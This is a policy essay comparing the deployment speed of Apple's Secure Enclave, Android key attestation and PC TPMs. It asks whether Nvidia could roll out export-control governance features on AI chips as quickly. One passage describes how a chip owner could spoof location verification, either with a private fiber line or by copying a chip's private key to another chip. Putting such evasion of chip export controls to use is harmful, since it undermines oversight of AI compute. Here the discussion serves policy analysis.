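# Does control by one company speed up hardware security? Apple, Android and Nvidia compared

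## Hardware security features and what counts as deployment

Hardware security features are circuits and fixed code that protect secrets, such as cryptographic keys, even when an attacker has taken over the rest of a device's software. Smartphones brought them to a mass market in two ways. Apple put a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, into the iPhone 5s, which it announced on September 10, 2013 and began selling ten days later (Apple, 2013). Every later iPhone model has one. Google develops the Android operating system but relies on many other companies for phones and chips. Key attestation lets outsiders confirm that a phone holds a key in secure hardware. Google did not require it on new phones with its app store until 2017, with Android 8.0.

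People who work on AI policy are interested in this history because they want something similar on AI accelerators, the data-center chips that train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the strongest ones to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it leaves the country. In one case CNAS recounts, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

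CNAS proposes building governance features into the hardware, meaning security features that let someone other than a chip's owner check or limit its use. The simplest is location verification, in which a chip answers a signal from servers at known places and the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Other proposals would cap the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, or make a chip slow down or stop when its license runs out. CNAS cites Apple's Secure Enclave as evidence that such features can work commercially, and the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency design with a built-in back door for government officials, as a cautionary example. If Apple could put a security processor into every new phone model from 2013 on, perhaps Nvidia, the leading seller of AI accelerators, could spread a governance feature just as fast.

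### How a bank can tell that a key sits in hardware

*Keystore Key Attestation* (Willden, 2017), a post for app developers on Google's Android blog, describes how a bank could let customers sign in from their phones without typing a long password. The customer signs in once with the password, and the bank's app has the phone create a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures and stays on the phone. The public key can only check signatures, so the app can safely send it to the bank, which stores it with the customer's account. At each later sign-in, the bank's server sends a random number, the customer touches the fingerprint sensor, and the phone signs the number with the private key. The server then checks the signature with the stored public key.

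All of this fails if a thief can copy the private key. Malware that controls the operating system can read any ordinary file, so the key must be stored where the operating system cannot read it.

One such place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the main operating system cannot read or alter. Willden wrote that in the vast majority of Android devices in 2017, the secure hardware was a special mode of the main processor. The processor switches between running Android and running a small amount of protected code, and the hardware keeps the two apart. On most phones the protected code runs in TrustZone, a technology from the chip designer Arm.

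A phone can instead have a separate security processor that does only the protected work, like the one in Apple's Secure Enclave. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that malicious software sharing a processor core with protected code can sometimes work out secrets from side effects such as timing, and that a dedicated core helps prevent this. Android's nearest equivalent is StrongBox, a stricter level of key storage in a dedicated tamper-resistant chip or core.

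Either arrangement needs a root of trust, the small piece of hardware and fixed code whose correctness every later security check relies on. The US standards agency NIST explains in *Roots of Trust* that designers often put it in hardware because malware cannot tamper with it there. When an iPhone starts, for example, the main processor passes the Secure Enclave a copy of the Enclave's own small operating system. Read-only code in the chip checks the copy's signature and runs the copy only if the signature is valid. Otherwise the Enclave stays out of use until the chip resets. Nothing checks the read-only code, and no software update can replace it, so any mistake in it is permanent.

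The bank still has a problem because it sees only messages. Its app can ask Android whether the key is in secure hardware, but an attacker who controls Android also controls the answer. According to *Key and ID attestation*, in the Android Open Source Project's official documentation, before Android 7.0 the system's key service accepted whatever the layer below it reported, and a remote server had no reliable way to check.

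Attestation closes that gap. It is a signed statement from hardware that lets an outside party check what a device is or what it runs. In Android's key attestation, the secure hardware issues a certificate for the new key and signs it with a different key, one that already sits in the secure hardware for this purpose. The main contents are these:

| What the phone signs | What the bank learns |
|---|---|
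| The new public key | Which key the statement is about |
| A challenge, meaning a one-time value from the bank's server | That the statement is fresh, and not a copy of an old one |
| The security level: software, TEE or StrongBox | Where the private key is |
| The limits on the key's use | Whether, for example, the key works only after a fingerprint or passcode |
| The startup state, system version and patch level | Whether the phone started with approved software, and how recent that software is |

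The server mostly checks a chain of signatures. A second certificate certifies the key that signed the first, another may certify the key that signed the second, and so on up to a root certificate. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells the bank to confirm that every signature is valid, that the root is Google's, and that none of the certificates is on Google's revocation list, since attestation keys sometimes leak. The server then checks that the security level is TEE or StrongBox and compares the remaining fields with the values it expected. It must do all this on a machine other than the phone, because a compromised phone could fake the results.

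The check on the root is essential because a phone that launched with a version of Android older than 7.0 can produce a certificate in the same format, but signed with a key that anyone can find in Android's published source code. Even a chain that passes every test proves only that the attested key is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure", so the bank is relying on Google's judgment as well as its own checks.

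Apple's counterpart for app developers is App Attest. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes much the same procedure, with a one-time challenge and a certificate chain that ends at an Apple root. The signed data also identify the app, so the server can tell a genuine copy from an altered one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has general names for these parties. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the device the attester, whoever examines its evidence the verifier, and whoever acts on the result the relying party. The bank here is both verifier and relying party. For AI accelerators, the attester might be a chip in a data center on another continent, and the relying party an export-control agency.

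The analogy is weaker here because the bank's customer wants the security check to succeed, while a smuggler wants to defeat it, has the chip in hand and may be well funded. CNAS concedes that companies do not typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand such an attacker, and that existing ones would need significant hardening.

### Five stages of deployment

It is easy to talk about when a security feature "arrived", and the word can refer to at least five different events:

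1. Specified: a company or standards body has set out what the feature must do.
2. Shipped in new products: customers can buy devices that contain it.
3. Present in most of the installed base: more than half of all the devices in use, old and new, contain it.
4. Switched on: the feature is active on the devices that have it.
5. Checkable by outsiders: a relying party can obtain proof of it from a distance.

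A hardware security feature can be announced, shipped, put to use and widely adopted on different dates, and the order can vary. Apple announced the Secure Enclave in September 2013, shipped it in the iPhone 5s the same month, and used it from the first day to store the owner's fingerprint data. Getting it into most of the iPhones in use took longer, because older models lacked the hardware and their owners had to replace them.

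Apps from other companies had to wait longer still, until iOS 9, to create keys in the Secure Enclave (Data Theorem, *Security and Privacy Changes in iOS 9*, 2015). Apple did not document the setting that allowed this, so Trail of Bits worked it out by reverse engineering (*Start using the Secure Enclave Crypto API*, 2016). App developers could not prove to a server that a key was in the Enclave until iOS 14 introduced App Attest, seven years after the iPhone 5s went on sale (MacRumors, 2020). Apple has since extended App Attest to Macs running macOS 27 (*Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026). Employers who manage fleets of phones have a separate tool, Managed Device Attestation, but on iPhones it requires iOS 16 and an A11 chip or later. Several earlier iPhones have a Secure Enclave but cannot supply this kind of proof.

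The familiar contrast between Apple in 2013 and Android in 2017 compares two different stages. Apple shipped secure hardware in 2013, whereas in 2017 Google began requiring new phones to let outsiders check for it. Android was about three years ahead of Apple on outside checking alone. Apple was ahead on including secure hardware in every new model, since Google required it only from Android 7.0 in 2016, and then only for new devices with a secure lock screen. Willden adds that many Android phones had secure hardware before it was required. Android's 2017 rule applied only to newly launched phones, while App Attest came with a system update that owners could install on iPhones they already had, so it could reach a large share of devices sooner despite starting later.

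In personal computers, a security feature can ship long before it is turned on. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and records how the machine started. Tom's Hardware quotes a 2016 Microsoft rule that required new PC models to include TPM 2.0 and enable it by default. Yet Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* says that most motherboards for people who build their own PCs ship with the TPM turned off. The rule covered new PC models, which may be why it missed motherboards sold separately. When Microsoft later required TPM 2.0 for Windows 11, many owners had to find the setting and turn it on themselves.

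Outside checks on consumers' PCs took even longer. The game publisher Activision uses them against cheating in Call of Duty. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) set November 14, 2025, as the start date for remote attestation of players' TPM settings, nine years after Microsoft's rule. By June 2026, players whose PCs failed the check could join only one playlist in each of two games, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026). TPMs could support remote checks long before this. The 2025 date marks when one large relying party began to act on them, and a different relying party would give a different date.

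For a governance feature, the stage that matters most is outside checking. An export-control agency learns nothing from a circuit that ships in every chip but stays off, or from one whose reports only the chip's owner can read. CNAS observes that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the functions that governance features would need. That is encouraging, but it is mainly a claim about which functions have shipped, not about whether outsiders can check them.

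### Integration and dominance

The usual explanation for Apple's speed is vertical integration, meaning that one company designs the chip, the firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), the operating system and the finished product. When Apple wanted fingerprint data in a separate processor, it could make matching changes to the chip, iOS and the phone on a single schedule.

Android is a fragmented ecosystem, in which those layers belong to different companies and each must act before a feature works. The bank's request for a hardware key goes first to Android's key service, which is part of the operating system, and then to a service that, according to the Android Open Source Project, the phone's manufacturer provides. That service passes the sensitive work to a protected program, usually inside TrustZone on an Arm-based chip that may come from another company. If any of these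 is missing or faulty, the bank gets no usable proof.

Market dominance means having a large share of one layer, which is different from integration. Microsoft is the clearest case of dominance without integration. Windows is the most popular operating system in the world, according to PC Gamer's *Windows 11 demands TPM 2.0 and here's what that means for you*, but most Windows PCs come from other manufacturers and have processors from Intel or AMD. Dominance let Microsoft set a TPM 2.0 requirement for Windows 11 that PC makers could hardly ignore, but they still had to implement it themselves. The TPM setting still has half a dozen names, depending on who made the machine's chip and firmware. Some versions of AMD's TPM firmware return an error during Activision's check and need an update. Activision can report such faults to the manufacturers, but it tells players that the fixes "ultimately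 come from manufacturers".

In phones, Apple had full integration but only a minority of the world market. Trail of Bits built a sign-in service on Secure Enclave keys and talked to a dozen banks about it. The banks liked the technology, but none would consider buying a product that worked only on iOS. Apple could put the hardware into every new iPhone without asking anyone, but it could not make banks and other relying parties use it.

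Nvidia dominates AI accelerator sales, but accelerators are only one layer of an AI server. Whether Nvidia is also integrated depends on who designs and controls the rest of the server, which can't be determined from chip sales.

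## Three answers to whether Nvidia could match Apple's speed

Think tanks, chip companies and academic researchers disagree about whether Nvidia could spread a governance feature as quickly as Apple spread the Secure Enclave. Some think it could, some think it could not or that trying would make the chips less secure, and others think Nvidia has the means but lacks a reason. Most of them are arguing about whether governance features are practical at all, but each position implies an answer about speed.

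### The case that Nvidia could do it

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) makes this case in the most detail. It proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating license (a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically). If either check failed, the chip would not run. Owners would therefore have to install security updates, and the manufacturer could repair flaws in chips it had already sold.

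To get from this design to a fast rollout, CNAS relies on four premises:

1. Consumer products already show that the idea works. On the iPhone, hardware keeps unauthorized apps from being installed, and CNAS calls the Secure Enclave "highly reliable".
2. AI chips already have much of the necessary function.
3. Only a few companies and countries would have to agree.
4. The work can proceed in stages, with a weaker version in use while engineers build a stronger one.

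The iPhone is good evidence that people will buy a device whose hardware blocks unapproved software. But whether Nvidia could move as fast as Apple depends mostly on the other three premises.

Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips it sells as AI accelerators) have much of the hardware. CNAS notes that the latest ones verify their firmware and stop owners from going back to older versions. The H100 model also has a TEE, and an attestation service that could be the basis for location checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, which a regulator might use to measure how much computing a customer does. Operating licenses also have a commercial precedent, since Intel sells chips with functions that customers unlock by buying a license, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues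 (2025) describe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

These functions mostly protect customers, but a governance feature has to work even when the customer tries to defeat it. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for metering a hostile user, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. CNAS doubts that the firmware checks would withstand an attacker with physical access to the chip.

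The premise that few parties would need to agree is stronger. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in chipmaking equipment as the companies that matter most. They add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule for those chips would therefore leave nearly all other electronic products unaffected. CNAS lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the main countries for the United States to consult. Apple needed nobody's agreement, but this group of companies and governments is still far smaller than the group of phone and chip makers behind Android. Ansari warns that this concentration may end before the research is finished.

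CNAS proposes starting before anyone has solved the security problem. In the short term, chip companies could send exported chips a firmware update with an early form of operating license, tied to the terms of the export license. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves permanent traces that an inspector can find. Later generations would come closer to being tamper-proof, making inspections less important.

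Apple's nearest parallel to the firmware step is App Attest, which also came to existing devices in an update. Unlike iPhone owners, smugglers would have a strong reason to refuse an update, so early firmware would help mainly with chips shipped with it installed. CNAS itself presents the firmware as an extra precaution for planned exports to places where smuggling is likely.

Starting with firmware still makes sense. O'Gara and colleagues put a high value on anything that works on chips already in use, because they expect that large changes to chip design could take several years to reach production. In the meantime, companies keep producing chips without governance features.

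#### What the 18-month estimate covers

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical effort. If Nvidia had begun that month, it would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028. That is not slow for a new chip feature, and the estimate is the best support for the view that Nvidia could keep up with Apple.

The estimate covers only the time to develop the feature, and CNAS allows a further four years for wide deployment, according to Ansari. It also may not cover fully tamper-proof chips, which would be needed against a smuggling network with government backing. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article from early 2026, reads a table in the CNAS report as giving four to eight years for those chips.

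Most importantly, the period CNAS estimated begins only when leading chip companies commit to the work. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* says these companies have not led work on tamper protection so far, and that progress appears to have stalled because the work is expensive and may earn little. Nearly three years after CNAS made its estimate, the lower end has passed, but the estimate has not been tested.

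### The case that it could not, or not safely

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) is a trade group for the American chip industry. It opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. In a March statement, SIA (2026) rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Other trade groups, Nvidia and some policy analysts have added to the case, which has four main premises:

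1. Nobody has shown that these features work on a global scale or against determined attackers.
2. A built-in control is a weakness that every chip shares.
3. Foreign customers will trust American chips less if they believe that Washington controls them.
4. Nvidia sells components, so it can't deliver a working feature without the companies that build and run the finished machines.

Only the last of these is directly about speed. The others are reasons to go slowly, or to stop.

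#### Testing at scale

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, calls location verification for chips "largely untested at scale" and adds that many data centers deliberately limit their outside connections. Some are air-gapped, meaning they have no internet connection, so a chip in one cannot answer a signal from a distant server. Several technology and chip associations went further in a joint letter, asking for validation "at a global deployment scale". The associations would prefer that NIST study and standardize the technology before Congress requires anything.

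The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. It calls the associations' position a Catch-22 because they oppose deployment, then cite the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work. The group says that location checks need only a software update, that working prototypes already run on H100 chips, and that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also notes that the bill would accept on-site audits instead for air-gapped sites.

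How much a prototype proves depends on how the check works. The server times the chip's signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip must be within about 150 kilometers. Internet routes are indirect and often congested, so most replies take longer, and a tight estimate depends on assuming how much of the delay came from the network. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the check to be accurate to about 50 miles (80 kilometers).

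O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to cheat. An owner with a private fiber line could reply faster than the server expects from ordinary internet traffic, making the chip appear closer than it is. An owner who can read the chip's private key could cheat more effectively by copying the key to another chip in an approved country and having that chip reply. More servers and repeated measurements help against the private line, but only secure key storage helps against key copying. A prototype that shows the measurement works therefore doesn't necessarily show that the key is safe.

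O'Gara and colleagues support this research, but their open questions overlap with the trade groups' complaints. They ask how to scale location checks to millions of chips, how to keep false alarms from disrupting honest customers, and how to accommodate air-gapped data centers. It is therefore fair to call the technology "untested". "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend for a basic location check, given the prototypes and Nvidia's own statement, though it is more reasonable for features that must withstand attacks by a government's engineers.

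The Catch-22 reply is a good answer to a demand for worldwide testing before any rule, but a weaker one to a demand for tests by skilled attackers, because those tests need only a few chips. CNAS has itself proposed such tests, including a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. It also proposes that the Commerce Department consider a chip's security features when licensing exports to different places, so that companies could gain experience in easier settings before anyone relied on the features in China. This gradual approach would take longer than an immediate mandate but much less time than waiting for proof at global scale.

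#### A weakness in every chip

Nvidia's objection would stand even if the technology worked as intended. The company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible tracking in its H20 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Reber argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring down a system. A kill switch, by contrast, is one mechanism with power over every chip that has it, and anyone who learns to operate it, including a hostile government, gains that power. Reber compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

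*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, makes a similar argument about location checks. American and allied customers would buy the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who broke the mechanism might be able to locate chips in sensitive government and military use.

Reber also rejects the comparison with smartphones. Reber writes that features such as "find my phone" and remote wipe are optional software under the user's control, unlike a hardware kill switch. That is a good answer to people who cite those features, but CNAS cites the Secure Enclave, hardware that no iPhone owner can remove. Its read-only code is also permanent in the way that worries Reber. Nvidia's GPUs have something similar. Ansari describes keys fused into the H100 at manufacture and a startup process that accepts only signed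 firmware.

If permanent security hardware is acceptable in those cases, the real objection must be to giving outsiders power over a chip someone else owns. The Secure Enclave mostly protects an owner's secrets from other people, and Tom's Hardware adds that Apple has long resisted government demands for back doors. Apple's record therefore shows how fast a company can spread a feature it chose for its own customers. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a company could spread a feature that a government wants and customers may not.

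Nvidia's objection also applies to some governance features more than others. It is fairly weak against a location check in software, which gives outsiders information but, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses, could not slow a chip or switch it off. The Fund quotes Reber's own line about user-controlled software in support. The objection is strong against an operating license like the one Ansari describes, in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. CNAS says that such licenses don't imply a remote shutdown at will, which it does not advocate, and that several parties could share the power to issue them. But whoever issues the licenses can still decline to renew one, and the chip then slows down when the old license runs out.

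#### Trust abroad

Trade groups worry that governance features would drive away American companies' foreign customers. TechNet argues that governments may turn to other suppliers if they see American rules as a threat to their control over their own technology. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that badly calibrated chip rules could erode the trust behind American dominance in semiconductors.

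DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to pursue location verification, but objects to a government mandate because it would look like American control. If that's right, the same software could spread faster as a product than as a legal requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the reverse. It argues that officials who can't track chips have to block sales to whole regions, which also drives customers away. Neither side offers much evidence about what foreign buyers would do.

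#### Components and finished systems

The structural argument is that Nvidia lacks Apple's vertical integration, because it sells chips that other companies build into their own machines. A location check needs the chip to sign a message, but someone must also install the firmware, a server must relay the message, and the data-center network must allow it out. If other companies control those other parts, Nvidia is in the same position as a supplier of chips for Android phones. It can ship the hardware on its own schedule and still wait years for the feature to work.

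Nvidia's post lists products that contain its GPUs, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and casino machines. No single company could update all of those as Apple updates iPhones, although Nvidia doesn't draw that conclusion in the post. Most governance proposals, however, cover only the accelerators in data centers. For those, the argument holds only if its assumption about who controls the rest of the server is correct.

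### The case that it depends on incentives or law

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that the main limit on hardware governance is adoption, and that technical feasibility matters less. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes that the hard part is getting companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD to take part before the law makes them. The argument has three premises:

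1. The technology is good enough to begin with.
2. Chip companies will not build governance features on a large scale until they gain from it or have no choice.
3. Governments can supply the reason, because they decide where the companies may sell.

Ansari's paper is a useful check on the claim about technology. It sorts 20 governance mechanisms by readiness. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build it. These are the ratings for the features most relevant to exported chips:

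| Feature | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's operations for a regulator | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling a chip remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
| Limits, built into the chip, on how many chips can work together | Speculative |

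Gomes's claim fits software location checks well. Ansari cites an estimate that they would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, using several dozen servers around the world, so money and engineering are unlikely to be holding Nvidia back. For the other features, adoption is one obstacle among several. Ansari says the main objection to remote disablement is political, since many countries would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their chips, but engineers would still have to build the feature.

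#### Paying with market access

Export controls cost chip companies a great deal of revenue, and CNAS wants the US government to use that as leverage. CNAS proposes "advance export market commitments", modeled on contracts in which governments promise to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. The Commerce Department would publish a list of security features and promise better access to foreign markets for chips that have them. It might agree not to extend controls to new countries or, for lower-risk customers in China, relax its policy of normally refusing licenses. Companies would fund the research themselves, without public money.

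CNAS's later paper gives a more concrete version, in which a chip would normally get a license for sale to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if it had secure location verification, and be refused one if it didn't. Nvidia would then lose sales by leaving the feature out, which might make the company act faster than any appeal to national security would.

Gomes cites precedents for offering access in exchange for good conduct. Since 2007 the United States has let approved foreign companies that accept monitoring receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which offered approved data centers easier access to chips, but withdrew it in May. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. These cases show that Washington is willing to bargain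 over access, but as Gomes describes them, none made access depend on a feature inside the chip.

The plan's weak point is that export policy has changed too often for companies to count on it. A major change to a chip can take several years, and the AI Diffusion Rule lasted about four months. A company that redesigned its products in return for market access would have to trust that the next administration, or the same one a few months later, would keep the bargain. Vaccine makers can rely on a binding contract, and an export commitment would have to be nearly as firm to have the same effect.

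Gomes also argues that chip companies have a reason to cooperate because one international standard would be easier to follow than many different laws. Companies and countries accepted common aviation standards on similar grounds. Gomes notes that 42 US states introduced AI bills in 2025, but that fewer than 10% of the bills tracked became law. The pressure to agree on one standard is therefore still fairly weak.

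#### Commercial motives and legal mandates

Chip companies may have their own reasons to build governance features. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia could use them to enforce its terms of service, since some customers have bought large numbers of cheaper gaming GPUs and linked them together to train AI. If Nvidia could detect this, it could keep its gaming and data-center products separate and charge more for data-center chips. AI developers also want better protection against model theft, which requires much of the same tamper resistance as governance features.

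*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* objects that chip companies would already have invested more in tamper protection if these motives were strong. Customers pay for confidential computing, which runs work inside a TEE so that the machine's operator can't see it, but it's less clear that they will pay for a feature that reports on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chip companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. SIA says that its members are committed to complying with export controls and strongly oppose smuggling. That is consistent with the Fund's point, because a company can obey the law and still have no financial reason to look for smuggled chips.

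A legal mandate would give Nvidia a reason to act, but it would not shorten the engineering. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* expects companies to begin serious work only after governments have drafted their rules, and adds about a year to its timeline for this. It gives a roughly 50% chance that the United States will require location verification on exported chips before 2028, a figure it says rests largely on intuition. Gomes would accept a slow start, because old chips wear out or become obsolete, so a rule that covers only new chips eventually covers most of those in use. Governments phased out leaded gasoline this way. The approach is sensible for a problem that can wait, but it means accepting that Nvidia would not match Apple soon.

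### Where the three answers part

One of the four questions behind the disagreement is why Apple moved fast. If the reason was control over the whole product, Nvidia would need similar control over AI servers for the comparison to be useful. If Apple moved fast because it wanted fingerprint unlocking to help sell phones, motive matters more, and a company with less control might move just as fast if it had a strong enough motive.

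The answers also differ on who must cooperate on an AI server. CNAS counts the few companies and countries that make advanced chips, while the structural argument includes everyone who has to act before a chip's signed message reaches a regulator. Who must cooperate can change with the design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that puts separate, narrow-purpose hardware in data centers. It finds that verifying compliance with rules on AI development in those data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That scheme might need less from Nvidia and more from the data centers' operators.

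How fast data centers replace their chips also matters, because a feature that needs new hardware can't spread faster than the hardware does. Tamper-proof chips have to wait for that replacement, while a software location check avoids most of the wait. This is why people can agree on the engineering and still give dates many years apart.

The last question is what Nvidia wants. The company has said that location verification is feasible, that it supports software its customers control, and that hardware kill switches should never exist. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, Nvidia appears to have already built location verification as an optional feature, so it may object more to compulsion and remote control than to location checks themselves.

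## How the Secure Enclave reached Apple's phones

Before Apple could sell the first phone with a Secure Enclave, it had to design the Enclave's processor, startup code and operating system, sepOS, and connect them to a new fingerprint sensor. The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of the Secure Enclave* (2025) describes the core of sepOS as completely different from the one that runs the rest of the device.

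### How the Enclave works

*Security enclave processor boot control*, an Apple patent (Polzin, Gautier and colleagues, 2015), describes how the Enclave stays separate from the main processor. The main processor can start the Enclave but can't reset it afterward, and can't cut its power without shutting down the whole chip. No other part of the chip can reach the read-only code that checks sepOS at startup. Once sepOS is running, the main processor can only leave requests in a mailbox and collect the answers. The patented design may differ from the one Apple sells, but The Eclectic Light Company reports that Apple's devices do use the mailbox.

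The Enclave's working memory is a region of the phone's ordinary memory, where an attacker might try to read or change the contents. At each startup, the read-only code generates a new random key. A dedicated circuit uses the key to encrypt everything the Enclave writes to this region and attaches a tag, a short code computed from the data and the key. The circuit checks the tag when the Enclave reads the data back. If the tag is wrong, the Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts. At first, an attacker could still put back an old block of data with its old, valid tag. Apple closed that gap with the A11 chip in 2017.

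Each Enclave also has a unique key, a random number fused into the chip during manufacturing. Software can encrypt data with this key but can't read the key itself. The phone's file encryption depends on it, so a thief who moves the storage into another phone can't read the files. Since the A9 chip of 2015, the Enclave has generated its own key in the factory, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see it.

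The Touch ID fingerprint sensor is separate from the Enclave, and its scans have to pass through the main processor, which malware might control. According to Apple (2026), the factory therefore gives each sensor and its Enclave a unique shared key. The two use it to agree on a temporary key, with which the sensor encrypts its scans so that the main processor can forward them but can't read them. The Enclave turns each scan into a map of the angles of the ridges, discards the finer details needed to reconstruct the fingerprint, and compares the map with the one it stored when the owner set up the phone.

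This pairing requires the makers of the chip, the sensor and the phone to coordinate closely. Apple already designed the chip and the phone, and in 2012 it bought a sensor company.

### The work before September 2013

Apple began selling phones with the Secure Enclave ten days after announcing it, but those ten days don't include the development time. Apple has not said when that work began. Patent filings and the purchase of AuthenTec, a Florida maker of fingerprint sensors, show only when parts of it were already under way.

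AuthenTec offered a new technology to several large electronics companies in late 2011 and early 2012. It was almost certainly a new kind of fingerprint sensor, according to The Next Web's *Why Apple really bought AuthenTec* (2012), which draws on AuthenTec's filing for its shareholders. Only Apple showed serious interest, and cost seems to have been the main deterrent for the others. Apple and AuthenTec began talks in late February 2012, and by March 9 they had an interim agreement to develop the technology while they argued about terms.

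On May 1, Apple offered to buy the whole company. Apple's representatives wanted to move quickly because of its "product plans and ongoing engineering efforts". Apple broke off the purchase at the end of May over problems it had found while examining the company, but the joint engineering work continued. The companies signed a deal worth about $356 million on July 26.

During the talks, Apple also told AuthenTec that it would struggle to develop the technology profitably for other big manufacturers. Those companies had dozens of smartphone platforms, Apple said, whereas it had a narrow range and could use the same part in very large numbers. Apple was trying to buy AuthenTec cheaply, so it had a motive to talk down the company's other prospects. Still, Apple was making much the same argument that people now make about Apple and Android, more than a year before the Enclave went on sale.

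MacRumors' *Touch ID Patent Applications Show Details Behind 'Secure Enclave'* (2013) traces two Apple applications, one for the sensor and one for fingerprint matching, to provisional filings in May 2012. The matching patent, *Efficient texture comparison*, divides the work between a slow secure processor and the fast main processor. The secure processor releases only a simplified version of the fingerprint, which the main processor uses to narrow down the possible matches. The secure processor then makes the final comparison. However, Apple filed the full application in March 2013, and a full application can include material that was not in the provisional one. The May 2012 date therefore shows that Apple was working on fingerprint matching by then, but not that it had planned to use a secure processor.

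Firmer evidence comes from five patent applications on the Enclave that Apple filed on September 25, 2012. *Trust zone support in system on a chip having security enclave processor* (Polzin, Keller and Williams, 2014), one of the five, lists the chip designer Jim Keller as an inventor. AMD (2012) announced on August 1 that Keller had joined the company, so he had presumably done this work at Apple before then, more than 13 months before the iPhone 5s went on sale.

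All these dates give a minimum lead time. The real one may be much longer, because work usually starts well before a company files a patent or negotiates over a part. MacStories' *Apple's Bionic Advantage* quotes Apple's chip chief, Johny Srouji, as saying that Apple starts designing a chip by looking three years ahead. He was talking about the A11 in 2017, but if Apple designed the iPhone 5s's A7 on the same schedule, the work began in about 2010.

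Apple needed at least 13 months to develop the Enclave, and plausibly about three years. That is similar to the 18 months to four years that CNAS estimated for adequate security on AI chips. Apple's history gives no reason to expect Nvidia to develop a governance feature faster than that, even with full control of the product. In August 2012, The Next Web guessed that AuthenTec's technology might appear in an Apple product within weeks, but it took another 13 months, even though Apple owned the company and was in a hurry.

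### From one model to the whole range

Apple released the iPhone 5s and the cheaper iPhone 5c on September 20, 2013, and kept the older iPhone 4S on sale (Apple, 2013). Only the 5s had a Secure Enclave, so it is slightly misleading to say that Apple put the Enclave into every new model from 2013 on. Every iPhone model that Apple introduced after that day has one.

Apple then took more than two years to stop selling phones without a Secure Enclave. MacRumors' *Apple to Reportedly Stop Production of iPhone 5c in 2015* (2014) lists the range in late 2014 as the iPhone 6, the 6 Plus, the 5s and a single version of the 5c. Only the 5c lacked an Enclave, and Apple discontinued it in September 2015, according to Cult of Mac.

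Sales went on longer in India, where Apple withdrew the 4s and the 5c on February 17, 2016 (MacRumors, 2016). The 4s had been selling there for as little as 12,000 rupees, about $175, and AppleInsider describes it as Apple's most popular iPhone in the country. The last known official sales of iPhones without an Enclave therefore came about two years and five months after the first iPhone with one. The true gap could be longer, since Apple may have sold older models later in other countries and shops could still sell leftover stock.

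Apple does not seem to have set this schedule for security reasons. MacRumors attributes the withdrawal in India to Apple wanting to raise its profits and average selling price there. Apple could have stopped selling these phones at any time without asking another company, but it kept selling them for as long as it wanted to offer a cheap iPhone. A company with full control over its products can still roll out security hardware slowly if the older product makes money.

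### The iPhone 5c and the FBI

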